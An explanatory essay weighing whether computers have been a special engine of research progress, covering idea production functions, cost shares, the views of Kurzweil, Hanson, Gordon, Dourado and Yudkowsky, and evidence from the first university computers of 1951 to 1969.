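# Are computers a special engine of research progress, or one important tool among many?

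## What the question asks

Researchers in almost every field of science and engineering use computers to control instruments, analyse measurements, simulate things too slow or too dangerous to try, and write up results. The price of a given amount of computing power has also fallen faster than the price of almost any other product. Economists and AI forecasters have therefore asked whether computers sped up research more than electricity, cars or air conditioning did. Answers range from "a special engine of progress" to "one important tool among many", partly because people mean different things by "special".

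Computers draw attention because their price has fallen. A computer sold today is a different product from one sold in 1980, so economists compare quality-adjusted prices, which correct for changes in what the product can do. If a $1,000 computer is replaced by another $1,000 computer that does twice the work, the quality-adjusted price has halved. Much of the fall reflects Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) trace that pattern back to 1971 and find it remarkably steady. It no longer holds strictly. Fortune (2024) reported that transistors are now close to atomic scale and that chipmakers are looking for gains in software and specialized chips.

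Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, among others. Computers belong in this category, but since it also includes the steam engine, membership alone can hardly make computers special.

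### Four meanings of "special"

In the plainest sense, computers would be special if they had contributed more to research in total than other technologies have. Total contributions are hard to compare because nearly all work in a modern laboratory would stop without electricity, and most of it would also stop without computers. If each technology gets credit for everything that would stop without it, the credits add up to far more than all the research there is. It makes more sense to take a period, say 1980 to 2010, and ask how much extra research the *improvement* in each technology added during those years.

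"Special" can also mean that a technology helps research in ways it doesn't help ordinary production. Cheap power helps a laboratory much as it helps a bakery, but some other inventions change how people make discoveries. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) describes these with the phrase "invention of a method of inventing", which the economist Zvi Griliches coined for hybrid corn. Double-cross hybridization was a way to breed many new varieties of corn, each suited to its own locality, rather than a single better variety.

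A technology can do well on this test but have limited effects elsewhere. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, changed how biomedical researchers work but has no obvious use in energy or aerospace. Robots may displace a lot of factory labour, but Cockburn and colleagues see little potential in robotics as such to change how people innovate. Optical lenses had both kinds of effect, through spectacles for the public and microscopes and telescopes for science. Cockburn and colleagues put digital computing in the same class as lenses, and add that economists understand the dynamics of such technologies poorly.

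A third thing people have in mind is a feedback loop, in which better computers speed up the work that produces still better computers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses a parable to explain what such a loop requires. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500. He has used money to make money, but only once, so his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings grow by 4% a year, and each year's growth adds to the next. If he reinvests only a tenth of one percent of the interest, the loop exists but hardly matters. Giving him some extra money and seeing whether his earnings then grow any faster would distinguish these cases.

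Many technologies have a feedback loop. A machinist, for example, can use a good lathe to build a more accurate one. In the comments under the post, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that a chain of factors, each encouraging the next, need not produce accelerating growth. The answer therefore depends on how strong the loop is for computers, as well as on whether it exists.

The remaining meaning is the power to replace researchers as well as equip them. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand. Electronic machines took over that task, but they did not replace the astronomers who had asked for the calculations. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) describes replacing researchers too as a longer-term prospect, writing that AI "could augment or even replace people as researchers". Yudkowsky contrasts engineers who use computers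 with engineers who run on them.

Whether machines can replace people matters because the number of people grows slowly, whatever the economy does, while a firm can order more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard growth models predict faster-than-exponential growth once AI can replace human labour. But in the simulations in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), past a certain point, giving AI more research tasks slows the growth of knowledge, because research then combines more closely related ideas.

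### A formula for the growth of knowledge

Economists put these possibilities into an idea production function, a formula that relates new knowledge to the researchers, tools and existing knowledge that produce it. A common version is

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ

- **A** is the stock of knowledge, and **dA/dt** is the amount of new knowledge that arrives per year.
- **S** is research effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest reading it as "scientists".
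- **δ** (delta) is the efficiency of research: how much new knowledge a given effort yields, other things equal.
- **λ** (lambda) covers crowding. At λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice the new ideas. At λ = 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues try as a check, they produce only 68% more, since some of them duplicate each other's work.
- **φ** (phi) is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. When it is positive, old knowledge helps. When it is negative, the easy discoveries went first and each later one costs more.

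*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for fitting this formula to data. It uses an equivalent form with the growth rate on the left-hand side and a parameter β in place of φ, where φ = 1 − β.

For a whole economy, researchers often measure A as total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 6% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital then accounts for 2 points of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 0.3 points for productivity. Because productivity is calculated as the remainder, any error in the other numbers carries over into it. It also misses any discovery that never reaches the market.

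Research productivity is the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort spent on it. Bloom and colleagues measure the rate of progress as the percentage growth of A. If φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers produces a lower percentage growth rate as A gets larger, so measured research productivity can decline even while everyone's tools improve. A decline may mean only that computers helped too little to offset the growing difficulty of the work, so it doesn't prove that they did nothing.

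Computers have no symbol of their own in the formula. They raise δ if they make each scientist more effective, and add to S if they do a scientist's job. If new knowledge also leads to better computers, which then raise δ again, this creates a feedback loop in addition to whatever φ already contains. Erdil and colleagues warn that someone who counts only the researchers in a field may miss better equipment, or the growth of computing for experiments, as a cause of its progress. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, avoid this problem by adding research capital, meaning equipment and software, as a separate input with its own exponent.

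### A higher level or faster growth

If a new tool makes research permanently 12% more efficient, laboratories produce 12% more each year than they otherwise would have. This is a rise in the *level* of research output. If the tool raised the *growth rate* of output, the percentage advantage would grow every year.

The effect of the one-time gain on knowledge depends on φ. If knowledge had been growing at 2% a year, the gain immediately raises its growth rate to 2.24%. The rate stays there forever if φ is 1, but if φ is ½ it drifts back to 2%, because each further percent of knowledge takes more work than the last. In that case the level of knowledge, A, ends up about 25% above its old path.

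If φ is below 1, lasting growth needs an input that keeps growing. In the formula, knowledge grows in the long run at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort. This is Jones's result, with λ/(1 − φ) as the degree of increasing returns. A tool that keeps improving can sustain growth in the same way as a growing number of scientists.

Besiroglu and colleagues find one further route to permanently faster growth in their model: a one-time shift towards research that relies more on capital. This works provided the scientists' contribution does not shrink by more than capital's contribution rises. Faster growth pays for more equipment, which makes scientists more productive, which in turn adds to growth. For illustration, they set φ at ½ and the exponent on scientists at ⅖. With these values, raising capital's share of research spending from about 5% to 20% raises long-run growth of knowledge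 from roughly 0.9 to 1.25 times population growth.

### The cost-share rule

We need only two numbers for a first estimate of the gain from better computers: how much computers improved, and the fraction of research spending that goes to computing, called their cost share.

A well-run laboratory buys computing until another dollar spent on it adds as much research as another dollar spent on salaries or chemicals. At that point, if computing takes 5% of the budget, 1% more computing yields about 0.05% more research. For larger changes, research output is multiplied by the improvement in computing raised to the power of computing's share of the budget. If computing becomes ten times better for the money, output rises by a factor of 10^0.05, or about 12%.

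A tenfold improvement in computing raises research output by only 12%, but if computing improves tenfold every five years, output grows by about 2.3% a year. That pace is faster than Moore's law alone, which gives a factor of nearly six over five years if computing power doubles every two. A tool with the same 5% share that improves by 3% a year adds only 0.15% a year to research output. After thirty years, computing would have doubled research output, while the slower tool would have raised it by less than 5%.

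A modest item in the budget can contribute a great deal if it improves fast for long enough, so what makes computers special depends partly on why they improved so fast. One possible explanation is the market-size effect, which means that firms tend to spend more on improving a product when more people will buy it. If that is the explanation, science has benefited at little expense from improvements driven by demand for computers in offices, homes and phones, and some other tool with as many buyers might have done as well.

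A 5% share for computing alone is probably generous for a typical university department and far too low for a laboratory that trains AI models. Besiroglu and colleagues report, from US survey data, that universities spend roughly 4% of their direct research budgets on capital equipment and software. In science and engineering, the figure was about 6% in 2020, with chemistry at 14% and physics at 15%. These figures include microscopes and spectrometers as well as computers, but they may leave out rented computing.

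### Where the rule breaks down

The share describes the value of a little more computing at today's prices. The value of a tenfold change also depends on how easily researchers can use computing in place of other things. The results below are for one tenfold improvement, starting from a 5% share.

| Use of computing in place of other inputs | Gain in research output | Computing's share of cost afterwards |
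|---|---|---|
| Impossible: every project needs fixed proportions | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Moderate: the share stays constant | 12% | 5% |
| Easy: a 1% fall in relative price brings 2% more relative use | 45% | 34% |

The 12% in the middle row holds only if laboratories keep spending the same share of their money on computers as computers improve. A rising share suggests the bottom row applies instead. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that research with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research in general, so the share can change a lot when methods change.

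The top row shows a bottleneck, a research task that limits the overall pace however fast the other tasks become. For example, a drug trial may have to follow patients for two years. Software that cuts the analysis of the results from a month to a second saves about a month, but making that software a thousand times faster would save less than a second more. Even free computing would add only 5.3% to research output in the top row, since it can save no more than the 5% that laboratories were spending on it.

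The rule also works only if laboratories spend their money well. If a grant pays for staff but not for machines, computing is scarce, and its true value is higher than its share of spending suggests. For research that nobody could do before, there is no share to start from. Before the telescope was invented, astronomers spent nothing on telescopes, so no calculation from their budgets would have predicted the discovery of Jupiter's moons.

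## Three answers and the case for each

A laboratory can use computing's share of its budget to work out what a little more computing is worth, but not whether computers changed the course of research. People who debate the second question have relied on history, analogies and small mathematical models. Some think computers are already a special engine of progress. Others think computers are one important tool among many and expect AI to be another. A third group thinks computers have been ordinary tools so far but expects a sharp break when AI does the research itself.

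Hardly any of these writers set out to rank research tools. Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky were forecasting AI, and Robert Gordon was asking whether American growth was ending. Their views on computers in research follow from larger arguments, sometimes only loosely.

### Computers as a special engine

The most sweeping case comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and his argument runs as follows:

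1. People build each generation of technology with the tools of the generation before. Better tools make the work faster, so the rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. The growth rate then grows as well.
3. Every particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out. Engineers then move to a new method, and growth continues.

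Computing is Kurzweil's best-documented example. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Moore's law covers only the last part of that curve, because integrated circuits came after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits or something similar to replace them.

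Kurzweil explained in a talk in the early 2000s why computers would speed up their own improvement. He recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, designers chose the high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of detail below them.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts this into two equations:

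V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

Here W is the knowledge of how to build computers, V is computing power per dollar, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power per dollar. Combining the two gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

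The two equations amount to the idea production function with φ at 1 and no scientists in it. In them, computing power alone produces knowledge, so exponential growth follows from the assumption and isn't evidence for it. A small change to the assumption makes a large difference. Suppose new knowledge arrives in proportion to the square root of computing power, because engineers still have to run experiments and build factories at their own pace. If computing power starts out growing at a rate of 50% a year, it will be 36 times greater after twenty years, compared with about 22,000 times under Kurzweil's equations.

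It's also doubtful that the doubling time shortened as Kurzweil describes. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Ilkka Tuomi's work on Moore's law, reports that the data tend to show a doubling time closer to three years than to the popular eighteen months. Over thirty years, that is the difference between a thousandfold improvement and a millionfold one. The transistor counts that Bloom and colleagues trace back to 1971 also rise at a steady pace. Kurzweil prefers to track speed per dollar, though, because changes in computer design also raise the speed a buyer gets.

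Kurzweil applies his law to all technology, and finds exponential growth in DNA sequencing, communications and miniaturization as well. His example from research is the human genome project. Early critics pointed out that the work would take thousands of years at existing speeds, but the speed doubled every year and the project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. This makes computers look more like the best-measured case of a general pattern than an exception to it. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles roughly every decade. If he is right, technology was advancing about eight times faster in 2010 than in 1980.

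A more modest claim is that computers already help sustain Moore's law, because people use them to design better computers. Tim Tyler's *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. Tyler argues that an explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and that people and their machines already form one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Software also helps programmers by translating high-level languages into machine code, managing memory, tidying up existing code and finding errors. When Tyler started out, he wrote machine code by hand for a computer with 32K of memory, and spent much of his time making programs fit.

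In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Tyler granted that Intel's chips do little directly for productivity at Intel. The larger effects come from outside the company, where the chips help the people who write the software tools Intel uses, the people who put information online that its engineers look up, and the firms that design its screens and keyboards.

This is a fair reply to anyone who looks for the feedback loop inside a single company. But a loop that runs through the whole economy is hard to measure and hard to credit to computers alone, since Intel's suppliers also depend on electricity and roads. Nobody could design a processor without computers, but this dependence doesn't show how much each improvement speeds up the work. Tyler uses the loop to explain why technology advances steadily, whereas Kurzweil uses much the same loop to explain why it accelerates.

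Economists make a narrower argument. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that most innovations raise labour productivity growth only while they spread, and that the effect fades when the market is saturated. They make an exception for general-purpose technologies and inventions in the method of invention, whose effects last much longer.

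If a new forklift made warehouses 10% more productive and took twenty years to spread, it would add about half a percentage point a year to their productivity growth over those years and nothing after that. A new way of designing forklifts would keep producing better ones after the first model had reached every warehouse. Its effect on growth would still weaken if good designs became harder to find, unless the design method itself kept improving.

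Probably the best argument for calling computers special is that they seem to be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, and their price has halved every few years. Hybrid corn helped plant breeders and few others. Lenses helped both science and the public, but their price did not fall that fast. This argument does not depend on Kurzweil's equations or an intelligence explosion.

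Cockburn and colleagues make the argument most directly for AI. They think AI may matter more as a general-purpose method of invention than as a way to make the existing economy more efficient. They have in mind research that relies less on routine labour and more on large datasets and algorithms that make predictions from them. But such a method helps only people who have access to it. They expect companies to race for control of the most important data, and suggest policies that encourage firms and public bodies to share it.

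### One important tool among many

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that progress comes mostly in small pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he gives the example of locomotives. The speed and energy efficiency of the best available locomotive have improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, in every academic field, a few papers collect a great many citations but account for a fairly small fraction of the total.

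He thinks the same is true of tools. Specific tools provide most of the value and the most general ones relatively little, whether in what people learn at school, what they learn on the job, or what gives one company an advantage over another. A big idea also usually needs many small matching ideas before it works.

One argument against treating computers as a special engine of progress is that their usefulness depends on thousands of other inventions. A general-purpose machine does little for a chemist until somebody writes the chemistry software, builds an instrument that produces digital data, and teaches people to use both. Each of these steps takes its own ingenuity, which is overlooked when people credit the result to the computer.

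Hanson doesn't rank computers against cars, air conditioning or electricity as aids to research, either in that conversation or in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016). But the 2016 notes do contain a general rule that bears on the comparison. Complex systems, such as ecosystems, economies and large programs, typically improve through many small changes of detail. The more parts a system has, the less an improvement to any one part does for the whole. Google's advances in software, for instance, gave it a large lead in its own industry but were small next to the world economy.

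Hanson also says that dramatic increases in the rate of innovation have been extremely rare. The Industrial Revolution was one, and he gives most of the credit for it to new ways for experts to communicate, such as scientific societies, and less to any particular invention, including the steam engine. This explanation can be used against the view that computers are just one more tool, because email and online journals are also new ways for experts to communicate.

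Hanson also writes in his book *The Age of Em* that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other tasks. Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces the passage. If he is right, a tool could transform university laboratories without affecting most sources of economic growth, such as the small changes a factory manager makes to a production line.

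Hanson's evidence is stronger against sudden leaps than against a special role for computers. Moore's law consists of many improvements in optics, chemistry and circuit design that added up to an enormous change with few conspicuous jumps. Citations are also a poor guide to the value of tools, because a biologist who uses a computer all day rarely cites one.

In 2016 Hanson proposed that people should use the previous half-century of ordinary software as the baseline for AI unless they have a specific reason to expect something different. He has also studied ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of American job were over about twenty years. Jobs that became more automated showed almost no change in wages or employment. In 2019, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, he forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away, but his argument about tools doesn't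 depend on that date. Open Philanthropy reports that he found rapid, massive increases in growth rates plausible in principle, and doubted only that a single superintelligent AI would cause them.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, compares inventions by what they did for productivity and living standards. His fellow economist Eli Dourado, in *The third Industrial Revolution has only just begun*, replies to a paper in which Gordon divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions:

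- **1750 to 1830:** steam power and railways.
- **1870 to 1900:** electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, indoor toilets, chemicals and petroleum, along with new forms of communication and entertainment.
- **Since 1960:** computers, the internet and mobile phones.

Gordon considers the inventions of 1870 to 1900 the most important. Their full effects took about a hundred years to spread through the economy, so the great period of growth lasted until roughly 1970. Computers replaced a lot of tedious clerical work, but much of that happened in the 1970s and 1980s. In Gordon's account, the computer revolution peaked in the late 1990s, and its main effect on productivity had faded away by 2012. Since 2000, he writes, inventors had concentrated on smaller and more capable devices for entertainment and communication. He does not think these changed productivity or living standards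 the way electric light, motor cars and indoor plumbing did.

He adds that some kinds of progress can happen only once. Until 1830, passengers and freight moved no faster than horses and sailing ships. Travel then got steadily faster until the Boeing 707 arrived in 1958. Airliners today fly a little slower to save fuel.

PBS's *technopessimism is bunk* (2013), an essay that rejects this kind of pessimism, gives a similar list of inventions that pessimists think nobody will match: air conditioning, running water, antibiotics, ready-made food and the washing machine. Both lists are about comfort and productivity, so they don't show whether a car or an air conditioner did more for research than a computer. Gordon's third revolution also groups a teenager's phone with a physicist's supercomputer, so a disappointing total is weak evidence about either.

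Dourado replied that Gordon had judged the computer revolution too early. A century ago, households could buy a single electric motor and attach it in turn to a sewing machine, a mixer and a fan. The writer Kevin Kelly later counted 20 motors in one room of his home. Dourado expected computer chips to spread in the same way, into cars, drones and appliances that act without supervision. He also counted advances in synthetic biology as products of the computer revolution, because few if any of them would have been possible without computers, though the same reasoning would make them products of electricity too.

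He later became much more sceptical. In his view, computing left the largest industries almost as they were because it did not touch the things that held them back. The argument has three steps:

1. What an industry can produce depends on whatever is scarcest. In housing, this is often permission to build. In energy and transport it is also largely a matter of regulation.
2. Computers, the internet and mobile phones made information cheap, but information was not the scarce thing in these industries. Where they did transform an industry, it was often a small one. Media make up perhaps 2% of the world economy.
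3. AI will make writing and analysis cheap, so it will run into the same limits.

Dourado's example from medicine bears most directly on research. According to figures he cites from the health news site STAT, the cost of a clinical trial rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. A trial with 3,000 patients would therefore cost $1.5 billion instead of $30 million. Savings on data analysis could not offset that increase.

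Clinical trials are part of research, so a bottleneck there slows discovery. Planning rules, by contrast, can stop people from building what engineers have already designed. This holds down measured productivity, but it doesn't show that computers failed to help the engineers.

Chess offers another reason for modest expectations. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tracks chess programs over more than thirty years. Computing capacity grew exponentially and the programs' algorithms improved at a similar rate, but their Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, rose in almost a straight line. If designing better machines is like playing chess, exponentially better tools will produce only roughly linear progress.

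This conclusion depends on the scale. A player with a 100-point lead in Elo rating should win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. With a 200-point lead the odds are about 3.2 to 1, and with a 1,000-point lead they are more than 300 to 1. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. Scientific progress has no agreed scale, so whether computers gave it a linear or an exponential boost depends partly on what people choose to count.

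### Ordinary tools until they do the research

Yudkowsky largely agrees with the sceptics about the computers on engineers' desks. He guessed in 2008 that much older or much newer machines would change the pace of work at Intel only slightly. He expects a very different effect if the engineers themselves run on computers.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* explains this with a deliberately unrealistic story. The engineers are software running on the chips they design. The robots they use for physical work get faster at the same rate as the chips. Yudkowsky also assumes that Moore's law depends on how much time the engineers spend thinking and building, rather than on calendar time.

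The engineers take eighteen months to double the speed of their chips. They now think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take only nine calendar months, and the eighteen after that take four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, at which point their speed would in theory become infinite. Yudkowsky notes that physical limits would prevent this. Even so, if the chips were already 256 times faster when the engineers got stuck for ten years of their own time, people outside would see a pause of only about two weeks.

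He tests the strength of the loop by imagining a windfall, as he did with the man and his bonds. If someone gave these engineers chips from six doublings in the future, they would immediately work 64 times faster.

Yudkowsky finds speed less interesting than intelligence, because a better mind is not just a faster one. He writes that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material, yet a chimpanzee can't do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five. If AI researchers were smarter than people as well as faster, the story about engineers on chips would understate the change.

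Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that better computer tools would help people build still better ones. Hanson had raised Engelbart's case early in their long debate, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2013), later published as a book. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions were like low-interest bonds. They made engineers somewhat more productive, but not enough to lead to many further improvements, and people still did the thinking at the same speed as before.

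Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for that debate, and Tom Davidson, who has modelled AI taking over research tasks one by one, also expect AI that replaces researchers to differ from computers that only equip them. In the idea production function, dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ, research effort S has so far depended mainly on how many researchers societies train and pay. If AI systems can do the work, S also depends on how many of them the available computers can run, so better chips and more efficient software add researchers.

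Suppose, for simplicity, that the amount of AI research effort rises in proportion to knowledge about computing. S then grows in step with A, and dA/dt becomes proportional to A^(λ + φ). What happens next depends on that exponent:

- If λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, the exponent is 1.25 and growth keeps accelerating.
- If the exponent is exactly 1, knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate.
- If λ is 0.75 and φ is 0, the exponent is 0.75. Knowledge keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls.

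Replacing researchers thus creates a much stronger feedback loop, but it doesn't guarantee an explosion. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* includes the mathematics of the first case, in which any exponent above 1 leads to infinite knowledge at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects this as a forecast because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks the historical data fit his double exponential better.

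Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's story in the comments under the post. He called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. Chip factories are an obvious omission. Engineers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. The story avoids this only because its robots speed up along with its chips. Yudkowsky accepts that if sensors and robot arms set the pace, their rate of improvement replaces computer speed in the equation.

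Tyler doubts the change would be sudden. He expects machines to be writing most of the code already by the time people drop out of programming altogether. People would review it often at first and less often as they came to trust it. On this view, AI could still transform research, but nobody could name the year it stopped being a tool.

### Where the three answers part

The table below shows what each answer leads us to expect on five disputed points. Not everyone who holds one of these views has addressed all five points.

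| Disputed point | Computers are special already | Computers are one tool among many | AI researchers would be different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of computers on research | Large, and spread across many fields | Useful, but uneven | Useful, but limited by the people involved |
| Comparison with older technologies | Larger than theirs | Similar to theirs or smaller | Similar to theirs so far |
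| No obvious acceleration in research as a whole | Harder problems hide the gains | No single tool is important enough to cause one | Human researchers still set the pace |
| Cause of rapid progress in hardware | Computers help to design better computers | Large numbers of buyers pay for it | Mostly buyers and human effort so far |
| Strength of bottlenecks | New methods get round them | Strong, and AI will face them too | Weaker once AI does the research |

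To show that computers are special, we would need to measure their effect on research and that of older technologies by the same standard. Evidence that a field sped up after it adopted computers isn't enough, since electric motors or refrigeration might have done as much in their time. Gordon's comparison doesn't provide this, because he measures effects on living standards and productivity, not research.

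Of the claims about overall acceleration, Kurzweil's is the easiest to prove wrong. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade, and a change that large should be hard to miss. Someone who thinks computers are special can make a weaker claim, that research would have slowed down far more without them. Testing that claim requires an estimate of how much harder the problems became, which no one can observe directly.

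According to Kling, Tuomi argues that computing hardware improves in response to demand. Dourado gives an example from a related product. A single high-quality gyroscope used to cost about a thousand dollars. After smartphones created a mass market, three gyroscopes, three accelerometers and a processor together cost less than ten dollars, which made cheap drones possible. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, the writer J. Storrs Hall recalls something similar in aviation. Hardly anyone invested in aircraft before 1910, but investment boomed once people saw that aircraft worked, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes.

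If demand accounts for most of the fall in computer prices, the feedback loop explains less of it. The two causes can also work together. Kurzweil's argument includes both, because he expects people to spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

AI's effect on research will depend mostly on bottlenecks. Dourado expects trials, permits and construction to limit progress however much thinking AI can do. Yudkowsky thinks human researchers are the slowest part of research, and that removing this limit would change everything else. Each could be right about different fields. Drug developers have to wait for permits and patients, which mathematicians rarely need.

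## What computers did for research where the effect was measured

American research universities got their first digital computers at different times between 1951 and 1969. Few could afford one in the early years, and researchers could rarely use a computer on another campus. For almost twenty years, scientists in the same subjects had a computer at some universities but not at others, so economists can compare the two groups.

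### The first university computers

In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (2026), Northwestern University economists Aldighieri and Malpassi traced 2,200 computers at 184 universities, mostly through old surveys. They matched the computers to about 650,000 papers that researchers at those universities published between 1940 and 1970. They had direct records of when 74% of the computers were installed, and dated the rest by the first survey that listed them. These dates are probably about right, because scientists of the time often named the computer they had used, and the names start to appear in papers soon after the recorded dates.

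To work out which subjects stood to gain most from computers, Aldighieri and Malpassi examined papers from 1940 to 1944, before digital computers existed. In each of 252 subfields, they measured the share of papers that mentioned calculation by hand, mechanical calculators or similar methods. They call a subfield exposed if its share is above the median for its broad area, such as the physical sciences. Crystallography, for example, relied heavily on slow calculation.

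The study does not use computing in the 1960s as its measure, because a subfield that boomed on government money would probably have used more computer time as well, and computers would then have got the credit for the boom. The wartime papers predict later computer use fairly well in the physical and social sciences but poorly in the life and health sciences, where the results are inconclusive.

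The method compares subfields as well as universities. Suppose that ten years after a university installed its computer, its exposed subfields publish 50% more papers than before and its other subfields 30% more. The output of the exposed subfields has then grown by about 15% relative to the others. If both groups grew by 30% over the same years at universities that didn't yet have a computer, the estimated effect of the computer is that 15%. A general expansion of the university doesn't affect the estimate, because it helps both groups of subfields. A national boom in physics doesn't affect it either, because it also reaches the universities without a computer.

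This comparison only works if, without computers, the gap between exposed and other subfields would have changed in the same way at every university. When a university got a computer depended partly on luck. New York University got a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. But a university that persuaded the Commission to support a computer may also have won Commission money for physics. The comparison cannot separate the effect of computers from the effect of extra funding for quantitative subjects at particular universities.

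The comparison also involves fewer universities over time. Every university in the sample had a computer by 1969, so a ten-year effect can be estimated only by comparing universities that installed one by about 1958 with universities that waited more than ten years longer. These two groups may have differed in other ways too.

Ten years after installation, exposed subfields in the physical sciences had gained 15% in papers published and 22% in citations per paper, relative to the other subfields. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% and 32%. The relative gain in total citations was therefore 40% to 45%. The gain in papers alone was more modest, at about 1.4% a year in the physical sciences.

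Aldighieri and Malpassi also followed each subfield separately, before and after installation. Subfields near the top of the ranking for wartime calculation published 31% more papers afterward, and those near the bottom 17% more. Citations per paper rose by 51% and 24%, respectively. Computers are unlikely to have raised output by 17% in subjects that hardly calculated, so part of these gains probably reflects the general growth of universities that were buying computers. The difference between the two groups is more informative: about 12% for papers and 22% for citations per paper, close to the main results.

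The overall gains are also less stable than the differences between the two groups. In slides from March, a month before the latest draft, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) reported that papers rose by 24% and 10% in the two groups, and citations by 29% and 12%. The difference in papers was almost the same as in the later version, but the difference in citations was smaller.

The number of authors in the exposed subfields also rose relative to the others, so some of the extra papers came from extra people. Research productivity may have risen by much less than 15%. Aldighieri and Malpassi doubt that people moved from one subject to another, because the less exposed subfields did not shrink, but new recruits would explain the growth just as well.

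### Old problems and new methods

The gains came much faster than the hundred years or so that Gordon allows for the great inventions of the late nineteenth century. Aldighieri and Malpassi think computers had their effect sooner in science because many researchers already knew what they wanted to calculate. Lewis Fry Richardson explained how to forecast the weather by calculation in 1922, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough for the forecast to be useful. Jule Charney and his colleagues ran the first successful forecast on a computer in 1950. In crystallography, a computer at Cambridge did the calculations behind John Kendrew's three-dimensional structure of the protein myoglobin, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 1962.

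The reference lists of papers that mention computers fit this explanation. Their typical reference is slightly newer than that of comparable papers, but their oldest reference is on average 1.3 years older. They also cite more work that other scientists had long ignored. Researchers seem to have gone back to ideas that nobody could use when they were new.

Physics Today's *The future of computational science—in 1977* (2013) quotes seven Bell Labs researchers who described the same change in 1977. They wrote that a complicated idea is worthless unless somebody can do something about it, and that computers had "significantly expanded the domain of tractable complexity". They expected the benefits to reach ecology, psychology and economics as well as physics.

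If this is right, the cost-share rule would have left out much of the effect. Meteorologists before 1950, like astronomers before the telescope, spent little or nothing on the tool that would change their work. For meteorologists that tool was computing, and they spent so little on it because the forecasts would have come too late to use.

Computers also changed the kind of research people did. Aldighieri and Malpassi used an AI model to rate how far each of about 177,000 papers was empirical, theoretical, about methods, or a simulation. They then trained a simpler program to rate papers whose full text they lacked. After a university installed a computer, the empirical share of its output fell, while the shares of simulation and methods work rose. Theory's share seems to have risen too, but that estimate is imprecise. The number of empirical papers still rose, but other kinds of work grew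 faster.

In plasma physics, theorists needed computers to solve governing equations that physicists had written down long before. Papers on methods turned towards algorithms and programming. Empirical researchers used computers mainly to process measurements and only later made heavy use of statistical regression.

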